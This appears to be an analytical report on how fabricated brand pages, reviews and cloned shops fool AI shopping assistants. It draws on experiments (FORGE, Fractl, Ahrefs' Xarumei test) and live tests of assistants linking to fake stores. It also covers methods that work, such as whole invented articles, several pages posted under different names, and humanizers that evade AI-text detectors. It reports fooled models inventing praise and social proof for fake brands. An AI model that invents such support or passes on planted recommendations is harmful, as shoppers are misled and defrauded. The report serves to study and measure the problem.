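Real operators write their own text instead of just swapping brand names, so Luo and Chen also tried two other methods on the top three pages, using five products from each category. One added a promotional paragraph of 120 to 180 Chinese characters to an otherwise unchanged page, much as an astroturfer adds a comment to a thread. The other replaced the whole page with an invented review article of 500 to 700 characters on the same website. A language model wrote both kinds of text.

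| Model | Name swapped | Paragraph added | Whole article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19% | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 68% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| Average of all twelve | 38% | 25% | 78% |

Whole articles worked best on eleven of the twelve models. Luo and Chen suggest that the exception, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may filter out articles that look synthetic. Whole articles resemble what the Apollo-9 demonstrators published, so the main figure of 42.7% may understate the effect of a campaign that fills the top three results with such articles.

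Added paragraphs were less effective on average than the other two methods, probably because the real brands stayed on the page. The invented name also appeared less often, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations. But two of the most capable models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, were more susceptible to an added paragraph than to a swapped name.

### Reasoning before the answer

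Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which might help them spot a fake. To test this, Luo and Chen ran two models on all 225 products with reasoning on and then off, keeping everything else the same.

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 38.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.4% | 71.6% |

Reasoning made both models easier to fool. 53 products fooled Qwen3.5-9B only with reasoning on, and 12 only with it off. This is good evidence about these two models, but both are small. The large commercial models did not offer the same way to switch reasoning on or off, so the result may not extend to them.

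The models' rates with reasoning on are also higher than their rates in the main experiment, where Qwen3.5-9B scored 45.8% and GLM 73.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the difference is 11 points, which is unexplained and more than half the size of the reported effect.

Models sometimes reasoned at length when they correctly rejected the invented brand. Across the six downloadable models, the median reasoning text was about 8,000 characters when the output mentioned the brand but did not recommend it, compared with about 1,400 when the model was fooled and about 1,300 when the brand never came up. Luo and Chen conclude that models catch the fake only through sustained scrutiny. But the reasoning might be longer because arguing against a brand takes more words than accepting it.

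#### Invented evidence for invented brands

Fooled models often added supporting claims that were not on the altered pages. When asked about screen protectors, two models made claims about the invented brand Langyu that appeared on none of the three altered pages. Claude Opus 4.7 said technical communities frequently recommended the brand and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation.

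Luo and Chen used a list of fourteen expressions to count such phrases and found them 1.5 to 11 times as common in fooled answers as in the others, depending on the model. A shopper may therefore see what looks like the opinion of many customers when its only basis is a name on a few pages.

### Fractl's test of nine models

Fractl ran a simpler experiment in July 2026 and included newer models. It gave each model six made-up search results about business software or cloud storage, each describing a different company. Five of the companies were well-established competitors. The sixth was either a small real company, such as Attio, or one Fractl had just invented, such as Vantreno.

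Fractl varied the position of the sixth result, its tone and the instructions to the model, and ran every combination eight times. In some runs it left the result out. This came to 672 runs per model and 6,048 in total. As a control, Fractl also checked the answers for an invented brand that it had not put in any result, and found no mentions.

With the neutral-sounding instruction "here are search results you may use", the models fell into three groups:

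| Models | Share of runs recommending the invented company |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, gpt-oss-120b | 94–100% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% |

In the other 69% of its runs, Claude Fable 5 left the invented company off the list and explained why. GPT-5.6 left the company out in 35% of runs, mostly without comment. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it with a caution in 44%. All nine models recommended the small real companies in 85% to 100% of runs, so the newest models were not rejecting every obscure company.

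Claude Fable 5 recommended the fake in nearly a third of runs, so ConsumerAffairs (2026) is too generous in describing the model as the only one that consistently identified it. Fractl excluded 50 of the model's 672 runs because they returned no text.

#### Why Fractl's rates are so high

Fractl planted one false result among six, and models included the fake in their answers nearly 100% of the time, while one altered page in FORGE rarely fooled a model more than a quarter of the time. The main reason for the difference is probably the number of places in the answer. Fractl's question allowed up to eight companies and the results supplied only six, so a model could include the fake without leaving out anything else. In FORGE, the model had to choose five products from ten full pages, many of which mentioned several brands.

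Fractl's figures show how often a model excludes a company it cannot verify, while FORGE shows how often a fake displaces a real competitor. FORGE is closer to what happens when a shopper asks for a single best product.

Fractl's results also show that the models' answers depend heavily on the retrieved results. When the small real company's result was missing, even the model that relied most on memory named the company in at most 17 of 48 runs. The models added an average of 0.02 to 0.70 companies from outside the results to each answer.

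#### Position and a glowing review

When all six search results were equally bland, the models mostly copied their order. For every model Fractl could score, 88% to 100% of the answers that listed the small real company gave it the same rank it had in the search results.

Fractl then put the company's result last and rewrote it as a glowing review, with a rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 2,300 reviews. The table compares the company's rank with this review to its rank with a bland description in the same position. The largest possible gain was five places.

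| Model | Average places gained | Runs in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.1 | 35 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 32 of 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9 | 26 of 48 |
| DeepSeek | 2.0 | 16 of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.9 | 19 of 48 |
| GLM | 1.4 | 11 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 6 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.1 | 0 of 46 |

Kimi often answered in prose instead of a list, so Fractl could not score it. For most of the other models, persuasive text outweighed a poor position. Claude Fable 5 kept the original order and wrote that the praise for Attio came from "a single review-style result rather than independent sources".

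That caution hurts honest sellers. Attio is a real company, and a new business with one enthusiastic, truthful review would not benefit from that review either.

Fractl used its own short texts and tested only two kinds of software. It publishes its data files so others can check the results. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were the newest models in the test, and rates for later models may differ.

### Invented brands on the live web

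Some marketers have published false pages and questioned finished assistants about them. These tests include the search step, but they have weaker controls.

#### A paperweight company with conflicting stories

For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the search optimisation company Ahrefs, created a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. He put 56 questions about Xarumei to eight AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Claude.

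At first, Xarumei's website was the only source. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 Thinking answered 53 or 54 of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's AI Mode often responded that they could find no evidence of the company. Perplexity failed about 40% of the questions, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi.

Makosiewicz then added a page of official denials to the website and published three false accounts elsewhere. A blog placed the company in a fictional Californian city, a Reddit post placed it in Seattle, and an article on the publishing site Medium placed it in Portland. The Medium article, written as an investigation, corrected some of the other false claims before adding new ones, including that the company had a founder called Jennifer Lawson.

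When he repeated the questions, Gemini and Perplexity gave planted misinformation in about 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini had earlier answered that the company might not exist, but it now described the company's Portland workshop and named Lawson as the founder. Both ChatGPT models gave misinformation in less than 7% of their answers and cited the official denials in 84%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated none of the misinformation and kept answering that the brand did not exist. However, it never used any of the pages, so its results don't show how it would have treated the false claims.

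Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* disputes the conclusion that AI prefers detailed lies to the truth. Its main objections are:

- Xarumei had no history or outside references, so nothing marked its own website as more authoritative than the other pages.
- The official page mostly declined to give details, while the false pages supplied the names and numbers that the questions asked for.
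- Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading. For example, one asked for the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights, which assumes that there are defects.

The first two objections are strong. A model had no independent way to tell which page was official, and a page that says "we do not disclose" does little to answer a question about staff numbers. The third objection, that the questions were leading, explains less. Makosiewicz asked the same questions before and after he planted the false accounts, so the wording of the questions cannot explain why Gemini's answers changed.

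Even if none of the pages was authoritative, a careful answer would have noted that they contradicted one another about the company's location and founder. The test still provides little evidence about recommendations, because its questions asked about a named company, not which paperweight to buy.

#### Fake experts

Authoritas, a search marketing company, found more resistance in December 2025 when it tested nine AI models on invented experts who had been quoted in the tabloid press. According to Kalicube's *Authoritas Asked 9 AI Models Who to Trust*, none of the fakes appeared when Authoritas asked for the leading experts on a subject. When it asked about them by name, the models failed 29.5% of the time and sometimes invented careers for them.

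Authoritas concludes that planted publicity can make a model recognise a name but cannot make it recommend that name over genuine authorities. Kalicube endorses this conclusion and has a commercial interest in it, because it promotes building a consistent, well-supported brand presence. Kalicube doesn't report whether the models retrieved the planted articles when answering the general questions. If the models didn't retrieve them, the absence of fake experts from the answers shows only that the articles ranked too low.

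#### Fake companies in open questions

In other live tests, invented businesses appeared in AI answers to general questions. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions* describes a test website for a landscaping business that published its own list of the best landscapers in Melbourne. The list appeared in AI answers within two weeks, in August 2025. The author, who works for a search optimisation agency, does not give a success rate or say which assistants used the list.

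In July 2026, the marketer Deana Burke bought a domain for $11.25 and spent about an hour building a three-page website for Morrowen, a natural deodorant that does not exist, according to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. She also published an article on Substack, but did not post on Reddit or make fake customer videos. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and other assistants began recommending the deodorant three weeks later.

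These cases show that a planted brand can reach an open recommendation. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people are more likely to publicise a successful test than a failed one.

### Why the tests disagree

Much of the difference comes from how the question is asked. If someone asks about Xarumei by name, the planted pages are almost the only ones that match, and the model has no competing product to choose. If someone asks an open question about paperweights, those pages would first have to outrank the pages of real sellers, and the model would then have to choose the invented brand over real ones. Authoritas asked both kinds of question about the same people and got opposite results.

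A very narrow open question can work like a question about a specific name. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article calling himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, a subject hardly anyone else had written about. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, while Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Burke's website also covered a narrow subject, with a page comparing magnesium and baking soda in deodorants for sensitive skin.

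The number of planted sources also matters. In FORGE, the average fooled rate for digital products rose from 13% with one altered page to 36% with three. Claude Fable 5 objected to the praise for Attio because it came from a single source. An operator could respond by publishing several articles under different names, as the Apollo-9 demonstrators did, and the articles would appear to corroborate each other. Fractl planted only one false result at a time, so its test does not show whether Claude Fable 5 would detect this.

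Finally, the tests used models from different periods. The Ahrefs and Authoritas results date from late 2025, and FORGE used pages from April 2026. Fractl found its lowest rates in models released after those FORGE tested. This suggests that newer models check unfamiliar companies more carefully, but the two tests differ too much in design for their percentages to show a trend. Within Fractl's test, the rate for Anthropic's models fell from at least 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Claude Fable 5.

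### When the page has to be found first

The main objection to FORGE and Fractl's experiment is that both start with the false page already in the model's input. Their rates are conditional on retrieval and overstate the risk to a shopper whose assistant may never find the page. For a single planted page, the overall chance of a recommendation is:

*P*(recommended) = sum over all ranks *r* of *P*(page appears at rank *r*) × fooled rate at rank *r*

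Suppose a planted page about a fake phone charger ranks first for 10% of relevant questions and lower in the top ten for another 30%. In FORGE, models recommended fake digital products an average of 13% of the time when the page ranked first and about 2% of the time when it ranked lower. At those rates, the charger would be recommended in 0.10 × 0.13 + 0.30 × 0.02 ≈ 0.019 of answers, or roughly one in fifty. The ranking figures are made up, and nobody has measured them for fake brands found online.

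The headline figure of 42.7% applies only when an operator controls the top three results. That is difficult for a popular product, although the operator may only need to post on three websites that already rank well.

A finished assistant may also take steps that these experiments did not allow, such as searching for an unfamiliar brand before recommending it. Finding nothing would be a useful warning. This protection worked in Gemini's early answers about Xarumei, but three planted pages defeated it in later answers. Assistants' answers also vary, so one test question cannot show whether an assistant is safe. In a separate Fractl study that ConsumerAffairs describes, roughly half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question again.

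Tests of live assistants include all of these effects. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes one test in which between 4% and 15% of answers showed a risky shopping site, depending on the assistant. The questions were about where to buy real brands, so the figures don't measure how often assistants are fooled by invented products.

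Multiplying an average exposure rate by the average rate at which models are fooled can also hide which questions are riskiest, because both rates probably rise for the same questions. Subjects such as a small restaurant category or a specialised deodorant have fewer good pages competing for the top results, and models know less about the real businesses. An operator can deliberately choose such a subject. The risk for phones and laptops is therefore likely to be lower than the laboratory rates suggest. It is likely to be closest to those rates for local services and niche products, where many honest small businesses also compete.

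## Why fabricated and genuine sellers are hard to tell apart

The fourth premise of the contamination argument is that a model cannot reliably tell false commercial content from genuine content. FORGE and Fractl's test measured how often models fail at this, but not whether anyone could do better with the same pages. A model can judge the content by the writing, by what it already knows about the brand, by how many sources agree, or by records kept elsewhere, such as a company register.

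### Judging a review by its text

The most pessimistic result about text comes from a University of Nottingham study, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first sampled 1,000 ordinary Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words. Over half contained a misspelling. They then gave product details to OpenAI's ChatGPT-o1 and told it to write casual, often brief reviews in the same style, with about five mistakes in every ten reviews and an occasional mention of a breakage or late delivery.

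A representative sample of 288 British adults judged 25 fake reviews mixed with 25 real ones from Amazon. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews and 35.8% of the fakes, and the more confident participants did no better than the others.

Seven language models each classified the same 50 reviews as real or fake three times, with accuracy between 35.6% and 50%. On average, they identified about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 labelled every review real. ChatGPT-o1, which had written the fakes, identified a fake once in 75 attempts.

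People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted glowing reviews with high ratings, whether or not a person had written them. The models were more likely to classify longer reviews as real, so they were more accurate on longer real reviews and less accurate on longer fakes.

The sample of fakes was small and came from one model and one product category. Meng and colleagues also defined "fake" as machine-written and assumed that the 25 Amazon reviews were genuine. Alma Economics estimated that 11% to 15% of reviews in such categories are fake. At that rate, about three of the 25 Amazon reviews would be fake.

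### Purpose-built detectors

Two months later, other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion using commercial detectors, which companies train specifically to recognise AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, took 1,992 passages written before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. These are the results for the Amazon reviews:

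| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed | GPT-4.1 reviews missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 2.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 8.9% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa (free, older) | 30.6% | 25.5–51% | 56.5% |

The first two columns make the detectors look slightly more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the texts they were testing. Even so, Pangram also did well on Amazon reviews of under 50 words, wrongly flagging 1.9% of the human ones and missing at most 1.5% of the AI ones. On restaurant reviews of that length, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the human ones and missed up to 6.7% of the AI ones.

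*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) supports this result. Pangram and GPTZero misclassified none of its 200 human texts, 50 of which were Reddit posts, and identified every AI text from a set of newer models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that such people also recognise AI text accurately, although familiarity with language models made no difference among the Nottingham participants.

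The studies disagree partly because they used different judges and different instructions for writing the fakes. The Nottingham team asked general-purpose chatbots to judge the reviews and did not try a trained detector. ChatGPT-o1 had a detailed description of how real reviewers write, including their mistakes, and this kind of imitation makes detection harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. They missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a basic prompt, but 10% to 18% when a model had first seen five passages by a particular author and imitated the style. The tested passages were about 500 words long, so the figures may not hold for reviews.

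Rewriting tools may also have improved since 2025. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten academic texts after a humanizer had processed them. Detectors are therefore unsafe to rely on against a seller who is trying to evade them, although it is too strong to call AI reviews undetectable.

#### Machine-written and fake are different questions

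Even a perfect AI detector would not separate fake reviews from genuine ones, because people write some of the fakes and honest customers sometimes use AI. Detectors also often flag text that a model has only polished. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of AI-polished abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Detectors could similarly flag a product page that a shop owner wrote in a second language and asked a model to correct.

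In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck says many detectors trained on text "don't work well" because paid human reviewers have a strong financial incentive to write something that looks authentic.

People who write fakes can also learn what to avoid from any published rule about style. *A Hybrid RAG Framework for Deceptive Review Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model when a classifier has low confidence about a review. The model is instructed to treat generic, promotional text as spam and "grounded, situational, imperfect, experience-based" text as genuine. The Nottingham team had asked ChatGPT-o1 to imitate almost exactly the qualities that this detector treats as genuine.

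### Brand knowledge as protection

A model that already knows the main brands in a category has something to compare a new name with. To measure this, Luo and Chen gave six downloadable models the FORGE questions with no web pages and recorded the five brands each one named. They then calculated how far each pair of models agreed:

*J* = brands named by both models ÷ brands named by either model

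If two models each name five brands and have three in common, *J* is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. The researchers averaged *J* over all pairs of models and all products in a category.

Models recommended fewer invented brands in categories where they agreed more. The correlation across the 15 categories was −0.65, so agreement accounts for about 42% of the variation in the fooled rate. Location does not explain the pattern. The questions about hotels and restaurants both asked for places in Shenzhen, but the fooled rate was 31.7% for hospitality and 81.7% for dining. The rate may be lower for hospitality because hotels often belong to well-known chains.

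A correlation over 15 categories can't establish that knowledge protects the models. When a few companies dominate a market, the retrieved pages also repeat the same names. The pages featured 74 different brands for home appliances and 135 for dining. In the four models for which Luo and Chen could compare the two measures, the number of brands in the pages predicted the fooled rate slightly better than how closely a model's own list matched the other models' lists.

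Models recommended invented smartphones almost twice as often in English as in Chinese, although English web pages contain plenty of information about Apple and Samsung. Information about famous brands evidently does not stop a model from also recommending an unfamiliar one.

Where brand knowledge does help, it works by favouring familiar companies, and a genuine company can be unfamiliar too. In Fractl's test, Claude Fable 5 usually left out the invented company but still recommended small real ones such as Attio. Some models could name those small companies without being given a page about them, so the companies had left traces in training data, and the result may reflect familiarity rather than an ability to tell obscure companies from fake ones. If a genuine company opened after a model's training data ended, the model would know as little about it as about an invented one.

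#### Noticing a fake and rejecting it

Across 1,350 FORGE cases with downloadable models, the model did not mention the invented brand in 340. In the other 1,010, it named the brand in its reasoning or answer, then rejected it in 307 cases (30%) and recommended it in 703.

Models wrote about six times as much reasoning when they rejected a fake as when they recommended one, which Luo and Chen take as a sign that only sustained scrutiny catches a fake. But arguing against a brand may simply take more words. The comparison also pools six models with very different habits. Qwen3.5-9B wrote about five times as much reasoning per question as GLM-4.6V-Flash and recommended far fewer fakes, so some of the gap may reflect which model was answering. A longer text is also more likely to mention any given brand, which moves long, cautious answers into the "noticed and rejected" group.

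The experiment that switched reasoning on and off avoids both problems, and it found that reasoning made two small models easier to fool. Long reasoning may accompany successful rejections without reliably producing them.

### Invented social proof

Social proof is evidence that other people have chosen or liked something. Models made up social proof for the screen protector Langyu, such as the claim that technical communities recommend it.

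The likely cause is the models' training text, in which reviews and buying guides usually describe a recommended product as popular and successfully tested. Once a model has listed a name, it is likely to add similar claims whether or not any page supports them. Luo and Chen also found fewer cautious expressions in answers where the model was fooled than in the others.

The study compared whole answers that included a fake brand with whole answers that did not, so it doesn't show that models invent more praise for fake brands than for real ones. In the answer that called the fake brand Langyu the king of value and reputation, DeepSeek V4 Pro also wrote that user communities recommend UGREEN, a real brand, as cheap and good. The shopper sees the same kind of praise for both and cannot tell from the wording which brand has customers.

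### What models find convincing

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) examined how models weigh web pages before anyone had tested models with fake brands. The researchers collected questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer matched its side, with each pair shown in both orders.

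The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. Relevance helped, and just adding a line at the top saying the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

Anyone who writes pages specifically for shoppers' questions has an advantage in AI product recommendations. An honest manufacturer's page about a fitness band may list the battery capacity but never include the question "which fitness band should I buy?", while a planted article can put that question in its headline.

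The models in this test, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, are old. The test gave them neither a page's address nor its date, and told them to use only the text provided. A current assistant can have access to more information. But when Wan and colleagues asked models directly how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with. A model's assessment of a source may therefore be a poor guide to how much that source affects its answer.

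Later work has not resolved the concern. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that conflicting evidence tended to lower models' confidence in an answer, but the effect was inconsistent and not statistically significant. The best sign of progress comes from Fractl's test, in which Claude Fable 5 objected to praise that came from a single source.

### Ten reviews from one author

Several sources that agree are worth more than one only if they are independent. The likelihood ratio of a review, *LR*, measures how strong it is as evidence. It is the probability of seeing the review if the product is good, divided by the probability of seeing it if the product is bad. For independent reviews, the ratios multiply:

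odds after reading = odds before × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × … × *LR*₁₀

If each independent favourable review doubles the odds that a product is good, ten such reviews multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Starting odds of 1 to 100 would become about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Suppose instead that one operator wrote all ten. Someone who posts one favourable review under a false name will post the other nine whether the product is good or bad, so those nine have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change the odds. Together, the ten reviews only double the odds, from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the probability is still about 2%. Even this is too high if the operator would have posted the first review regardless of the product's quality, because then that review isn't evidence either.

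A reader who mistakes the second case for the first overestimates the evidence by a factor of 512. Real cases often fall in between. For instance, ten bloggers may all have rewritten the same press release, which makes them close to one source even though none of them is lying.

A model can easily mistake pages with a common origin for independent sources, because retrieved pages have different addresses and apparent authors, and the text may not reveal that they are connected. In FORGE, altering three pages instead of one nearly tripled the average fooled rate for digital products. Telling models to be sceptical of brands without several independent sources did not help on average. A model that counts three altered pages as three independent sources will conclude that the brand meets this requirement.

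Comparing the wording of the pages catches mainly careless operators, since a language model can word each page differently.

### Honest newcomers look like fakes

To be cautious, an assistant could exclude every shop that lacks mentions from people unconnected with the seller. How well this works depends on the share of candidate shops that are fake.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 2% of candidate shops are fake, and that 95% of fake shops and 10% of genuine ones have no independent footprint. Among 10,000 shops, 200 are fake and 9,800 are genuine. The rule flags 190 of the fakes and 980 of the genuine shops. The probability that a flagged shop is fake is:

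*P*(fake | flagged) = 190 ÷ (190 + 980) ≈ 0.16

The rule flags 95% of fake shops, but also 10% of genuine ones. Excluding every flagged shop removes about five genuine shops for each fake, because genuine shops are so much more numerous that a tenth of them outnumbers all the fakes.

The result changes a great deal with the pool of candidates:

| Illustrative pool | Share fake | Genuine shops with no footprint | Flagged shops that are fake | Honest shops excluded per fake |
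|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate shops | 2% | 10% | 16% | 5 |
| Shops from a source with many scams | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.4 |
| Newly opened shops | 4% | 60% | 6% | 15 |

In all three rows, 95% of the fakes have no footprint. The 4% matches the share of newly registered shopping domains that Bitaab and colleagues flagged as fraudulent. That share is probably too low because their classifier missed many fraudulent domains. The 60% is a guess, but most shops that opened last month probably have no independent mentions yet. Among new shops, the rule would therefore exclude mostly honest businesses, just when they most need to be found.

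A second signal can help if it is independent of the first. Suppose it appears in 80% of the flagged fakes and 5% of the flagged genuine shops in the 2% pool. An assistant that excluded only shops with both signals would remove 152 fakes and 49 genuine shops, so about 76% of the excluded shops would be fake. It would also miss 48 of the 200 fakes, up from 10 with the first signal alone.

Domain age is a poor choice for this second signal. A genuine shop with no footprint usually has a new domain as well, so checking domain age mostly flags the same genuine shops again.

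### Signals that are not on the page

One explanation is that AI systems lack access to the records that would distinguish genuine sellers from fabricated ones. The two may look the same in a retrieved snippet, but a genuine shop receives payments and sends goods to real customers, and much of this activity is recorded.

Review platforms provide the best evidence that outsiders can detect fabrication. Hollenbeck and colleagues looked for fake reviews on Amazon by checking which products shared reviewers, the same clue that Alma Economics found most useful. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they applied the method to 65,000 home and kitchen products with 11 million reviews and found about 1,500 products whose sellers were likely buying fake reviews. They worked from outside Amazon but needed millions of reviews, whereas an AI assistant normally retrieves only a handful of pages.

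A platform can also use data that outsiders never see. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, describe a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that works in three steps:

1. It finds the 25 recent reviews that most resemble the one in question.
2. It links these reviews to accounts, devices and internet addresses, and collects other reviews connected with them.
3. It gives the whole network to a language model, which looks for signs of coordination and delivers a verdict.

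In a test on part of a collection of 300,000 JD.com reviews, the system caught 90.1% of the fakes, and 98.8% of the reviews it flagged were fake. Two methods that examine each review by itself caught 60.1% and 64.8%. Removing accounts, devices and other such links from the network reduced performance more than removing the similar reviews.

Most of the team work for JD.com, and the paper does not explain how the company established which reviews were fake. In the Nottingham tests, Qwen2.5-Max caught 8% of the fakes from the text and product details. JD.com's system also relies on a Qwen model, but one with access to records of who posted what from which device. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap in results is large enough to suggest that these records matter more than how well the model reads the text. *TH-GNN* (2026) similarly reports that the links between users and products remain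 informative when the text of fake profiles is indistinguishable from that of real users.

For shops, the useful records are more scattered:

| Record | What it can reveal | Where it falls short | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration date | A new website behind a claim of long trading | Honest new shops have new domains | Anyone with a lookup tool |
| Company register | Whether the company exists, since when and where | A cloned store can copy a real company's details, and some sole traders are not listed | Anyone, where the register is public |
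| Payments | Refund disputes, and many shops paid through one account | A new shop has no history | Banks and payment companies |
| Deliveries | Whether goods arrived and where they came from | Goods can arrive and still be worthless | Carriers, marketplaces and the seller |
| Reviewers' accounts and devices | Whether reviews have a common origin | Honest people can share a device or connection | The platform that hosts the reviews |

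An assistant that reads only snippets doesn't see a seller's domain registration date, its entry in a public company register, or its payment, delivery and device records. One that can browse or call other software could check the first two while the shopper waits. It can't see the other records unless the companies that hold them share the data or its own operator handles the purchase.

The two public records are most useful for testing what a seller claims. C'est La Vie's website said it had spent 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter. A shop with that history would normally appear in old business records, and finding nothing would count heavily against it. A new domain would not contradict an honest shop that says it opened in March. Checking for contradictions therefore avoids excluding many of the new shops that would fail a rule requiring an established public history. It still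 produces some errors, since an old family shop may have only recently gone online or changed its name.

Payment records are probably harder to fake than anything on a website. Bitaab and colleagues found that ten merchant accounts were behind more than half of the fraudulent domains they traced. A payment company could see that connection, but an assistant comparing the shops' pages would find hundreds of apparently unrelated sellers.

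The reply is therefore right about most established sellers and about reviews on large platforms, where records exist that can distinguish genuine from fabricated. It is weaker for posts on the open web, because no single company knows whether a Reddit account, a blog and a review site belong to the same person. It fails for a shop on its first day, because an honest owner and a fraudster may both have a new domain, a newly registered company and no customers, and there may be no record that tells them apart until one of them takes an order.

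## How often live assistants send shoppers to fake stores

An assistant could check a seller's domain and company registration before passing on a link, but tests of deployed products in 2026 found that assistants still send shoppers to fake stores. The rates in these tests already reflect how often the assistants come across such stores. Most of the questions asked where to buy a real brand, so the main danger is a cloned store or a seller of counterfeits.

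### The Podqi test

The largest test comes from Podqi, a company that finds and removes counterfeits for brands. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The brands included Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset as well as much smaller labels. Landymore reports that the questions covered the top websites selling a brand, whether the brand ships internationally, and its regional websites.

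Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. These figures include answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. The last column of the table is Podqi's breakdown multiplied by the overall 9%.

| How the risky site appeared | Share of answers with a risky site | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended as a place to shop | 57% | about 5% |
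| Shown without comment | 34% | about 3% |
| Shown with a warning | 9% | about 1% |

About one answer in twenty therefore recommended a risky site.

ChatGPT warned shoppers in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site, the highest share of the three assistants. If Podqi collected equal numbers of answers from each assistant, which fits the overall average, ChatGPT produced most of the warnings in the test. Perplexity and Gemini would then have warned shoppers in only around 3% of their answers with a risky site.

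#### What Podqi counted as risky

Podqi's category covers shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains, so not every answer in the 9% would have led to theft. A cloned store may steal card details, while a counterfeit seller may deliver a passable imitation. An abandoned domain does nothing at first, but if a fraudster later buys it and sets up a fake shop, old answers will lead shoppers there.

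Podqi also earns money from the problem it measured. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* describes how Podqi helped the streetwear brand Hellstar take down more than 100 fake websites in three months. That account is promotional too, since Podqi took part in Comcast's start-up programme. The work gives Podqi experience in recognising fakes, but also a reason to define them broadly. Its software also looks for unauthorised sales. A small shop that resells genuine goods without the brand's permission is not a fake store, and it is unclear whether Podqi classed any such shops as risky.

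#### Regional shops and small brands

Assistants included risky sites in 16% of their answers to questions about international delivery and regional websites. Some answers named regional shops for brands that have none. When no such shop exists, an impostor's page may be the closest match to the search. In one case, Perplexity sent shoppers to a site whose address put "us" before the name of the clothing brand Stüssy. Perplexity called it the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items", according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026).

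Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. A small brand's own website has fewer links from other sites, so a copy can outrank it more easily. Models also have less information about small brands.

Podqi wrote the questions itself, and its rates depend on the mix of questions it chose. Someone who asks which running shoes to buy, or where to find Birkenstocks in their own country, probably faces a lower risk than the test average. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have records that would show how often real shoppers ask about regional websites, but Podqi does not.

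#### The fall between the two rounds

The share of answers that included risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, although both took place in September. The assistants may have improved, or hosts may have deleted some of the sites.

The 6,795 answers work out to exactly 45 per brand. Answers about one brand are likely to rely on the same few websites, so the test provides less evidence than 6,795 independent answers would. If one prominent clone went offline, dozens of answers could change. The test had only two rounds, a few weeks apart, so the results don't show whether the lower rate lasted.

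#### The companies' responses

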